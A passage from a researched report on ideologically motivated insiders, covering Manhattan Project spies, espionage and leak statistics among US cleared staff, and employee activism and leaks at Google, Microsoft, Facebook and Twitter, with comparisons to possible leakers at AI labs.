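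Of the four spies, Hall is the most relevant to AI labs because his stated motive concerned the technology he was helping to build. Fuchs and the Seborers were already loyal to communism when they arrived and might have spied on any secret work they were given. An AI researcher who leaked a model to stop one company or country from controlling it would be reasoning much as Hall did.

### David Greenglass and his family

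David Greenglass, an Army machinist, helped make molds for the explosive lenses that set off the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a Soviet spy ring in New York and recruited him through his wife, Ruth. In November 1944, Soviet officers reported in another Venona cable that Ruth had agreed to help in "drawing in" her husband. Greenglass gave Rosenberg handwritten notes in January 1945. In June he sold a sketch and several pages of notes to a Soviet courier for $500, and in September he gave Rosenberg sketches of a lens.

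Rosenberg assured a Soviet officer that Greenglass was completely reliable and "devoted to our cause", according to The New York Review of Books, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Ehrman (2002), in *The Brother*, a review of a biography based on some 50 hours of interviews with Greenglass, describes him as less committed. Rosenberg had taught him Marxism when Greenglass was a teenager, and Greenglass followed him without question but "truly didn't believe in much" and never joined the Communist Party. By the time of the interviews, Greenglass had turned against both communism and Rosenberg, which may have affected his memory.

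Greenglass received the $500 seven months after his family recruited him, so money probably didn't start his spying, though it may have encouraged him to continue. Family influence seems to have mattered most. By the definition used here, Fuchs and Hall were ideological insiders, Seborer probably was, and Greenglass probably wasn't.

### How often staff spied

The Army's technical unit had over 1,800 members at Los Alamos by September 1945, according to Y-12. Soldiers made up 42% of the workforce, so if they all belonged to this unit, the total workforce was about 4,300. The total would be higher if many other soldiers worked there, but some counts put the staff at only a couple of thousand. The laboratory started small in 1943 and shrank after the war. If it averaged 1,500 to 3,000 people over three and a half years, that would be roughly 5,000 to 10,000 staff-years.

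Four spies in that time is a rate of 4 to 8 per 10,000 staff-years, or 3 to 6 without Greenglass. Four is also a small number to calculate a rate from. If spies appear independently and at random, finding four is consistent with an underlying average of about 1 to 10. Given this and the uncertain headcount, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 per 10,000 staff-years.

Any undiscovered spies would make the true rate higher. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) speculated that perhaps ten unknown Western scientists had given nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union with no financial motive. Hall's name became public soon afterwards, and Seborer's about 25 years later.

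Nobody counted the laboratory's left-wing staff, so the rate of spying among communist sympathizers is even less certain. It would be 4% if 100 people there had strong communist sympathies, or 1% if 400 did. Those headcounts are guesses, but a large majority of the sympathizers must have kept the secrets they were trusted with. The physicists Frank Oppenheimer and Philip Morrison and the philosopher David Hawkins had all belonged to the Communist Party before they worked at Los Alamos, and no good evidence has emerged that any of them spied there.

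Even so, all four known spies had communist connections, and none of the thousands of other staff is known to have spied for the Soviets. This is evidence that communist conviction made spying more likely, though it probably overstates the effect, because Soviet intelligence looked for recruits among communists and the FBI looked for spies among them. But recruitment can't explain everything, since Fuchs and Hall, who knew far more than the two technicians, both volunteered. Neither needed to be persuaded by a recruiter like the one in Sella Nevo's scenario, who wins over an idealist with a well-chosen story.

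The damage was also large for so few spies. Hall's biographers, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, estimate that Hall and Fuchs together sped up the Soviet bomb by two to five years, according to The Nation. Other estimates for Fuchs alone are closer to one or two years.

### Scientists who objected openly

Many more of the project's scientists objected openly than are known to have spied, though most of the objectors worked at other sites. The best-known objector at Los Alamos was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left in late 1944. The Nation attributes his departure to the exclusion of the Soviets from the project, but Rotblat later wrote that he had joined to deter a German bomb and saw no reason to stay once he learned Germany wasn't close to building one. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat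 showed that parts of the file were false, and they let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

The other main protests came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945, seven scientists led by James Franck sent the government what is now called the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited site first. In July, about 70 people signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard also sent the petition to Los Alamos, but its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, discouraged staff from circulating it. The Army kept the signed copies, and Truman probably never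 saw them.

The dates don't support the conclusion that Los Alamos had spies because its staff, unlike Chicago's scientists, could not protest. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all agreed to help the Soviets by the end of 1944, months before either Chicago protest. Chicago was under suspicion too. According to Klehr and Haynes, investigators saw a Soviet intelligence officer meeting Clarence Hiskey, a project scientist there. Still, the official response to dissent could not have encouraged the spies to object openly. The FBI monitored Bohr after he approached Roosevelt, and security officers treated Rotblat's resignation as a possible plot.

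Soon after the war, scientists from Los Alamos, Chicago and Oak Ridge formed a federation to lobby politicians and the public about atomic weapons. Their first message, according to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, was that there was no secret to keep, which was close to the Franck Report's argument. The federation gave scientists who feared an American monopoly a legal way to campaign against one.

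### Whom the security officers suspected

Army counterintelligence paid close attention to political beliefs at Los Alamos but concentrated on Oppenheimer, who was not one of the spies. His wife, brother and former fiancée had all been communists, and he had given money to left-wing causes. Agents followed him, opened his mail and listened to his calls. In June 1943, security officer Boris Pash recommended removing him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought him essential and ordered his clearance.

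The officers had reasons besides Oppenheimer's politics to suspect him. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before reporting the approach and then lied about the details. Lying to investigators is a better reason for suspicion than giving to a cause. But no convincing evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer passed on any secrets, and removing him would have deprived the project of its director while leaving the spies in place.

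Those spies attracted little attention. Hall passed his security check even though his sympathy for the Soviet Union was obvious, according to the Kirkus review of *Bombshell*. Britain had vetted the team of scientists Fuchs arrived with, and MI5 had cleared him despite old reports that he was a communist. Hans Bethe, his division leader, told the FBI that Fuchs never seemed to press colleagues for secrets, because he already knew as much as anyone. Greenglass told his biographer that he "just listened" while the scientists talked openly about their work.

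The Nation reports that Hall told one Los Alamos colleague, his former Harvard roommate Roy Glauber, that he had met a Soviet agent. Glauber kept quiet, and when the FBI asked about it in 1966, he denied knowing anything. Vetting and colleagues did little to help the FBI eventually identify the spies. The Venona cables pointed to Hall and Fuchs. Fuchs's confession led to the courier Harry Gold, who identified Greenglass. An informant inside the Communist Party heard about Seborer from Needleman. Agents questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors never charged him.

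After the war, security officers looked harder at political ties. In 1949, Seborer's commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overruled the officer, and Seborer moved to another Navy job. He never received a clearance there and resigned in 1951. The investigators knew that he associated with communists but did not know that he had been a spy. His brother Stuart, then a civilian employee of the Army, faced a similar inquiry in 1949. He swore that he was "vigorously and emphatically opposed to communists", and the Army dropped the case. But in August 1950, while being considered for a job at the State Department, he learned that he would not get a security clearance. Screening for belief eventually worked against both brothers, but only after Oscar had left Los Alamos and Stuart had got through the Army's inquiry by lying.

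In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his old associations were used against him. By then he had spent years arguing over nuclear policy with Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman. According to *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018), Strauss wanted more and bigger weapons, while Oppenheimer thought they would speed up the arms race and make the country less safe. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed, four to one.

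In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision on the grounds that the process had been biased and had broken the commission's own rules. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance, so the annulment doesn't prove that the wartime officers were wrong to look into his communist ties. The case is relevant to belief as a warning sign because the commission treated those ties as grounds for excluding Oppenheimer only after he had opposed its chairman on policy. Groves had known about most of them in 1943 and cleared him anyway.

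## American defense and intelligence staff since 1947

Since 1947, the United States has run security checks on millions of soldiers, civil servants and contractors. Many took their jobs for the pay or the training, but their employers appeal to patriotism when recruiting, and soldiers and civil servants swear an oath to defend the Constitution. No other mission-driven workforce has such a long public record of betrayals, because so many offenders were prosecuted.

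### What the offenders wanted

The fullest study of that record is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), from the Pentagon's research center PERSEREC. Herbig used mainly public sources to study 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offenses. Most had passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to. Herbig also included seven people prosecuted for leaks, as well as unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls or stole trade secrets.

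Coders recorded every motive they found evidence for and, when a person had several, chose one as primary. Herbig calls these judgments subjective. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime because spies tend to make their intentions sound better once they are caught, but for some offenders the only evidence is what they said later.

| Sole or primary motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
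|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 (4%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Just over half of the offenders (109) had more than one motive, as did two-thirds of the most recent group. Money was at least a minor motive in 136 cases, divided loyalties in 65 and disgruntlement in 59.

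The table has no separate row for ideology. Herbig's "divided loyalties" category covers anyone who put another country or cause before the United States. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years without pay because they believed in its revolution. Kendall was an ideological insider and Gwendolyn was his accomplice. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer who grew up in British Palestine, gave Israel classified documents because he wanted to help the country. He seems to have acted more from attachment to Israel than from a belief about what was right. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates ideology in the ordinary sense. It could also leave out some people who acted on ideology, because a person who leaks a program they think is illegal may feel loyal only to the United States.

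The number of people who began spying mainly because of divided loyalties fell from 1.3 a year in the 1980s (13 people) to 0.9 a year from 1990 to 2015 (24 people). Their share of all offenders still doubled, from 18% to 36%, because the number who spied mainly for money fell faster, from 4.7 a year to about one. The Soviet Union had been the main buyer of American secrets, and nobody who began after 1990 is known to have made a million dollars from selling them. Investigators may not have caught everyone in the later group by 2015, so both falls could be somewhat smaller than they look.

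Some people who study spies doubt that either money or ideology is the real motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, at first wanted $50,000 to pay off debts, but later said the money mattered as proof that he "was not a failure". John Irvin, in an essay on insider spies, makes a similar argument about ideology, that spies want to feel righteous or superior and a cause gives them an excuse. That may well be true of many of them, but a person's beliefs still determine which acts will feel righteous, so an employer has reason to care about those beliefs even if the underlying motive is vanity.

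### Why other counts give different answers

Two years later, PERSEREC published *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which examined 83 people who took material from the Defense Department without authority, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Money was again the most common motive, and ideology, this time listed under that name, came second. The two studies come from the same center and must share many cases, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The later sample is closer to a workforce, though. All but one of the 83 were current or former military personnel, civilian employees or contractors of the department, whereas 62 of Herbig's 209 had no clearance when they began, and several of those were spouses or friends of someone who had one.

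Collections that cover ordinary employers count different kinds of misconduct. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure gathered insider cases from several industries. The categories in its *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* include fraud, illegal searches of records and sabotage, as well as the theft of sensitive information. People nearly always commit fraud for money, so a collection with many fraud cases will show a small share of ideological cases whatever the staff believe.

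The telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report is broader still. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company PT Security, attributes 12% of the breaches to insiders, including those who made a mistake. Financial gain was a motive in 88% of cases and espionage in 13%. Those motive figures combine insiders with outside attackers, most of whom belong to criminal gangs, so they are almost no help in explaining why employees betray their employers.

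All these samples also depend on who gets caught. A spy has to contact a foreign government that American counterintelligence is already watching, while a leaker may need only a reporter, who will usually try to protect the source. According to Herbig, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009, and the department opened 26 investigations, identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them. The Obama administration then prosecuted more leakers than all its predecessors since 1945. According to a CIA essay on the psychology of leaking, leaks were not a leading threat in 2003 but had since become one. The number of leakers in the statistics therefore depends on prosecution policy as well as on how many people leak.

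The leakers look more ideological than the spies. Of the seven leakers in Herbig's sample, five strongly objected to something they saw at work and five enjoyed playing the expert, with three in both groups. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, thought the White House was underestimating Iran and passed secrets to two pro-Israel lobbyists who he hoped would influence policy. He also asked one of them to recommend him for a White House job. Many unprosecuted leaks have nothing to do with conscience, since officials leak to test a policy or to make themselves look important. Still, a count made up mostly of convicted spies probably understates how often cleared staff disclose secrets out of belief.

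### Manning, Snowden and Winner

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Reality Winner all gave secrets to publishers or journalists without being paid. Their beliefs formed at different times, and they had different alternatives to leaking.

Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010, including military logs, diplomatic cables and a video of an American helicopter killing civilians. Her beliefs developed after she enlisted. Through a boyfriend, she met hackers in Boston who believed information should be free, and in Iraq she turned against the war. She complained to a supervisor about corruption in the Iraqi police, and his indifference upset her more than the corruption did. She could also legally have gone to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

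The Army knew Manning was in distress. She had mood swings and violent outbursts, was struggling with her gender identity, and complained that she had nobody to talk to, at a time when the military discharged openly gay soldiers. Officers had doubts about sending her to Iraq but needed analysts. This combination of personal strain, visible warning signs and a poor response closely matches the critical-path model. Herbig thinks Manning had no specific misconduct in mind and attributes the leak largely to ego, idealism and bad judgment. That seems too dismissive, because the helicopter attack was a specific event and Manning wanted people to see it first. Her distress may explain why she acted when other disillusioned soldiers did not, but not what she chose to publish.

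Snowden's change of mind was slower. He enlisted in the Army in 2004 hoping to fight in Iraq, and in 2009 he wrote in an online chat that people who leaked secrets to newspapers deserved to be shot. He then worked with computer systems for the CIA and for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In those jobs he came to object to surveillance as he learned more about it, and he also objected to drone strikes and torture in interrogations. He began copying files around April 2012 and took an estimated 1.7 million documents. He had made up his mind by the time he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in 2013, and he later told the South China Morning Post that he had taken the job for the access.

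Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked how laws and executive orders rank against each other. He could have gone to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but contractors had weaker protection from reprisals than government employees. He had also watched the prosecution of Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained through official channels before he contacted a reporter. A secret court had been approving the surveillance for years, which would have made a complaint that it was illegal harder to win. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal. That ruling supports Snowden's objection to one program, but he also took and released documents about foreign intelligence operations, which the ruling did not address.

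The NSA seems to have known little about Snowden's views. It gave him the broad access of a systems administrator, and some of his colleagues let him use their credentials.

Winner's politics were easier to see. After six years as an Air Force linguist, she joined an NSA contractor in Georgia in February 2017, having already criticized President Trump on public social media accounts. That May, aged 25, she printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. Although she already disliked Trump when she took the job, her specific grievance came from the work. She told the FBI that she couldn't understand why the information wasn't already public.

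There is no public evidence that Winner raised her concern with anyone inside before leaking the report. She had the same formal channels as Snowden, but they were poorly suited to her case. Inspectors general investigate waste and lawbreaking, whereas Winner had found a report she thought voters should see, and keeping a true report secret is normally part of an agency's job. An AI researcher who thinks the public should know about a worrying test result could be in a similar position, even at a lab with an excellent procedure for reporting misconduct.

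The NSA identified Winner quickly. Its logs showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. The FBI arrested her on June 3, less than four weeks after she printed it, and a judge later sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

### Jack Teixeira's audience

Jack Teixeira did as much damage as many insiders who acted on their beliefs, though he had little ideological motive. He was a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who began posting classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, for friends on the chat service Discord in 2022. He held strong anti-government opinions, so a survey of beliefs might well have flagged him. But he shared the documents to impress this small group and was not trying to expose anything. Other people spread them more widely in 2023, and a judge later sentenced Teixeira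 to 15 years in prison.

Jack Teixeira's superiors had more warning than Snowden's or Winner's. Colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and supervisors told him the next month to stop looking into material he didn't need. They caught him doing it again early in 2023. An Air Force inquiry found that some members of his unit had deliberately failed to report what they knew. His superiors could have stopped him for breaking the rules without knowing anything about his politics.

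### A rate for cleared staff

Published clearance totals can be used to estimate how often cleared staff offend. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) gives official estimates of about 4.2 million clearances in 1983 and 3.2 million in 1993, and the first full count, 4,266,091 people in 2010. *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (Federation of American Scientists, 2016) reports that the total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4,249,053 in 2015. If the number changed steadily between those dates, the United States had about 100 million cleared staff-years from 1990 to 2015. Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 37 began offending in that period while holding a clearance.

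The table below counts each person once, in the period when they began. It assumes there were 4.2 million cleared people throughout the 1980s and 1.4 million with Top Secret clearance throughout 1990 to 2015. The Top Secret figure is close to the counts for 2010 and 2015.

| Cleared group | Known offenders | Staff-years | Offenders per million staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–1989 | 50 | 42 million | 1.2 |
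| All, 1990–2015 | 37 | 100 million | 0.37 |
| Top Secret, 1990–2015 | 26 | 36 million | 0.7 |
| Secret or lower, 1990–2015 | 11 | 64 million | 0.17 |

Divided loyalties were the main motive for 36% of all offenders who began in the later period. If the same share applies to the 37 who held clearances, about 13 of them acted mainly from divided loyalties, or 0.13 per million staff-years. Adding Snowden, whom Herbig left out because no court had tried him, and the four cleared leakers who objected to government policy would bring the total to at most 18, or 0.18 per million staff-years.

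The estimated rate for wartime Los Alamos, 4 to 8 spies per 10,000 staff-years, is more than a thousand times higher than these rates. Much of the gap arises because these rates count everyone with a clearance, including many people who rarely see a secret that a foreign government or a newspaper would want. At Los Alamos, a large part of the staff worked on a single secret that the Soviet Union badly wanted. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information, of whom only 2,949,756 had it. The Top Secret rate is about four times the rate for lower clearances, which also suggests that access matters a good deal.

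Undetected leaks could change the estimate more than anything else. The 153 leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009 come to about 7.5 per million cleared staff-years, 20 times the rate of known offenders. Some people must have leaked more than once, and nobody knows the leakers' motives. But if a tenth of those leaks each came from a different person acting on belief, the ideological rate would be about 0.75 people per million staff-years, four times the higher estimate above.

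### What vetting and patriotism prevented

Vetting let some spies in, though nobody can count how many it kept out. At least 138 of Herbig's 209 offenders held a clearance when they began. A few were motivated by belief and planned their spying. Ana Montes began working for Cuba in the mid-1980s, around the time she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, and took practice polygraph tests while training in Cuba. She became the agency's top Cuba analyst and spied for about 17 years. Cuban officers also told Kendall Myers to look for a job with access to secrets. A better background check might have caught Montes and Myers, but it could not have caught Manning or Snowden on entry, because they did not yet hold the beliefs they later acted on.

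Jaros and colleagues also compared each offender's behavior before arrest with the official reasons for refusing a clearance. The most common matches were foreign ties, personal conduct and careless handling of protected information. Financial problems, drinking and drug use were among the least common, even though money was the most common motive. Other people's observations were more useful. In 32 of the 83 cases, someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and nearly a quarter of the offenders told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing.

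Computer monitoring has mostly helped identify leakers after they leaked. In 2011, in response to Manning's leaks, the government ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programs that audit how staff use their systems. Snowden began copying files the following spring. Winner's printing record led investigators to her, but The Intercept already had the report.

Patriotism may be one reason why so few cleared staff betray secrets, though the threat of prison and the limits on access probably matter too, and the case files can't show how much each contributes. In a few cases, patriotism helped motivate a leak. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator who leaked wiretap transcripts because he feared an Israeli attack on Iran, told the judge that "idealism and misguided patriotism" had got ahead of him. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, believed the government was defying a Supreme Court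 ruling that let detainees challenge their imprisonment. In January 2005, he printed the names of all 551 detainees, cut the pages to index-card size, hid them in a valentine and mailed them to a civil rights lawyer in New York. The lawyer gave them to a court, and the FBI traced them to Diaz. At his sentencing he still thought the detainees' treatment was illegal, but he admitted he had had other ways to object and was ashamed of having sent the names anonymously.

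## Employee activism and leaks at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter

Nobody knows how many of Edward Snowden's colleagues shared his objections, because people with clearances can't debate secret programs in public. Employees of large technology companies can object more openly, and since 2018 thousands have signed petitions or joined protests against their employers' contracts. Reporters have followed what happened to many of them, so their record gives a rough idea of how often people with strong, openly stated convictions later misuse their access.

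### Google's Pentagon and China projects

In March 2018, Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) describes an internal petition that asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a clear policy against building technology for war. About 4,000 employees signed and about a dozen resigned, according to *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 staff at the time, so nearly 5% signed. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo (2018) they were "less and less impressed" with how the company listened to people's concerns. As Hirschman would expect, employees objected before they resigned.

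On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. A celebratory email went out to the signers that afternoon. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes it, so someone probably passed it to a reporter. Other leaks were more damaging. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but The Intercept obtained emails in which colleagues expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year.

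That August, The Intercept reported that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly internally. The Intercept had internal documents and a source who objected to the censorship on moral grounds. It reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking for enough information to make ethical choices about their work, and several resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

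Most of the 1,400 could not have objected earlier, because they didn't know Dragonfly existed. A leak by one or a few people allowed everyone else to protest openly. The few who knew could have complained to their managers, but they could not have organized a petition without revealing the project. Hiding a controversial project may help a company avoid an argument, but it also leaves the people who work on it with fewer alternatives to leaking.

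Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the Maven and Dragonfly leaks, so their number is unknown. Even if 20 people who signed the Maven petition had leaked something, they would have been 0.5% of the signers. Some leakers may not have signed anything.

### Google's dismissals in 2019 and 2024

In November 2019, Google fired four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, for what it called data security violations. These included opening and sharing information from other employees' work, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. The next month, Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had written code that showed colleagues a pop-up reminder of their labor rights when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired that was known for opposing unions. Berland and Spiers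 were among several employees who had criticized Google for hiring IRI and for its contracts with US Customs and Border Protection, Fortune (2020) reported.

If Google was right, all five were insiders, because four had looked at material they had no business reason to see and Spiers had changed software on colleagues' computers without proper approval. But lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize, thought Google was using its security rules as a pretext, and in December 2020 they filed a complaint over the dismissals of Berland and Spiers. The complaint alleges that Google enforced its "need to know" policy only against organizers, according to Vice. It also alleges that in November 2019, the month it fired Berland, Google banned staff from looking at colleagues' calendars without a business purpose to discourage organizing.

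The board later issued a complaint accusing Google of breaking the law in all five dismissals. The Verge reported that Berland settled in July 2021 on undisclosed terms, while the rest of the case was still open. The settlement left the claims about Berland untested. Rivers, Waldman and Duke also sued Google, arguing that its old motto, "don't be evil", was part of their employment contract.

The dismissals in 2024 followed protests and did not involve data. Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. A staff group called No Tech for Apartheid had campaigned against it since 2021, speaking at company meetings and handing out fliers in Google's offices, according to OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024). On April 16, 2024, more than 100 protesters joined sit-ins at offices in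 New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 employees (Alba and Love, 2024) and about 20 more the following week. The organizers put the total at about 50, which Google would not confirm to National Review.

Google said that protesters had blocked colleagues from working, and police arrested nine of them. But a sit-in requires no special access to a company's systems, and Google didn't accuse the group of stealing or leaking anything. Counting everyone Google fired for misconduct as an insider threat would therefore overstate the total for these two episodes about tenfold, even if all five engineers had done what Google alleged in 2019.

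### Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military

Microsoft also fired eight employees for protesting between October 2024 and August 2025, out of a workforce of about 228,000. In October, it fired two who had organized a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. The following April, two engineers interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. Microsoft fired one and cut short the other's notice period. It fired another employee in May 2025 for interrupting a speech by the chief executive, and four more that August after a protest camp on its campus and a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

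In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed its work for the Israeli defense ministry in response to concerns from employees and the public, and had found no evidence that the ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025), reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence.

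Nine days later, Microsoft announced a new review by an outside law firm. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry had been using.

The protesters claimed some of the credit, telling The Verge that Microsoft had acted less than a month after their sit-in. Public pressure may have helped, but the review was already under way when the sit-in took place on August 26. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without looking at a customer's data. He had an interest in playing down leaks by his own staff, but his explanation is plausible, because Israeli officers would have known what they were storing. The protesters also pointed out that most of Microsoft's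 contract with the Israeli military remained in place.

Google's staff had stopped Maven mainly through a petition and resignations. A Microsoft employee who compared the two reviews in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that leaking achieved more than protest.

The table below compares the numbers for the Google and Microsoft disputes. Staff totals are approximate and cover the whole parent company.

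| Dispute | Signed or protested | Total staff | Dismissed | Publicly accused of misusing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | 4,000 | 85,000 | None known | None known |
| Chinese search engine, 2018 | 1,400 | 89,000 | None known | None known |
| Google labor organizing, 2019 | No reliable count | 119,000 | 5 | 5, disputed |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Over 100 | 181,000 | 28 to about 50 | None known |
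| Microsoft and Israel, 2024–2025 | No reliable count | 228,000 | 8 | None known |

The last column leaves out the leakers because the companies never publicly identified them, so the dismissals are better evidence of who protested than of who misused their access.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook's internal research

Frances Haugen's motive is much better documented. She joined Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. In a published conversation, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), she said that she contacted Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on the day in December 2020 when Facebook dissolved her team, Civic Integrity. Facebook said it was spreading the team's work across the company, but Haugen took the decision as a sign that Facebook's leaders had given up on changing the company from within.

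Her story closely fits the theory of ideological contracts. She had joined to work on a particular problem, and she turned to an outsider when she thought her employer had abandoned it, although she still had a job. For a time she was also torn about leaving, because it would mean one fewer person working on the problem.

Horwitz had approached Haugen first, like the sympathetic journalist in Sella Nevo's scenario, but unlike Nevo's recruiter, he did not disguise who he worked for. He said he had pushed her for answers but had never asked her to take documents. Haugen said his regular contact kept her going through months with a new boss and a new job, when she might otherwise have "lost the thread". She already had the conviction, but she might not have acted on it without an interested outsider.

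Deciding to leave Facebook made Haugen more active as a leaker, because it gave her a deadline for collecting documents. She had moved to Puerto Rico, where Facebook's rules did not allow her to work, and in the spring of 2021 she had about a month to decide whether to move back or quit. She chose to quit and spent her last weeks looking for documents well outside her own job, including slides that Instagram's managers had shown to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. She was working on counterespionage by then and expected Facebook to catch her "basically every morning", as Horwitz put it, but nobody did.

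Frances Haugen filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, and gave documents to Congress and the Wall Street Journal. One complaint alleges that Facebook misled investors and the public about its part in spreading misinformation and extremism around the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. Zuckerberg replied that the selection of documents was misleading. Federal law protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, so Haugen was a protected whistleblower when she filed her complaints. That protection doesn't automatically extend to giving the same documents to a newspaper, which arguably made her a leaker as well.

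She said she believed that 10 to 20 million lives were at stake over the next 20 years, mostly in poorer countries where many people reach the internet mainly through Facebook. Compared with that, she thought ten years in prison would be bearable. She gave this estimate, which is her own, on stage more than a year later, so it may not reflect exactly what she was thinking in 2021. Still, the threat of dismissal or prosecution would do little to deter anyone who reasoned this way, including someone who feared an AI catastrophe.

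Haugen was one of about 60,000 employees. She told Horwitz that many of her colleagues on the integrity team had felt the same conflict. Hardly any of them are known to have copied documents on the scale she did.

### Twitter's deactivated account and its Saudi informants

On November 2, 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter blamed a customer support worker on their last day, and many people assumed it was a political protest. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Man Who Deactivated Trump's Twitter Account* (2017) recalls speculation that it had been "an act of civil disobedience". Later that month, a contractor named Bahtiyar Duysak came forward and called it a mistake. "In my case, it was just random," he said, according to DW's *German behind short-lived closure of @realDonaldTrump* (2017). Duysak had good reason to deny doing it on purpose, but the only public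 evidence of an ideological motive is that the account was Trump's. If he had not given the interview, the incident might well have been counted as ideological sabotage.

Two Twitter employees who helped Saudi Arabia did far more harm. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In December 2014, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, gave Abouammo a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), Abouammo then repeatedly looked up private details of an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. The aide also sent him three payments of $100,000, two of them after he had left Twitter. The trial judge found a good deal of circumstantial evidence, but no direct evidence, that Abouammo had passed on the details.

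A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and he received a 42-month sentence. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying an invoice because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his other convictions (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

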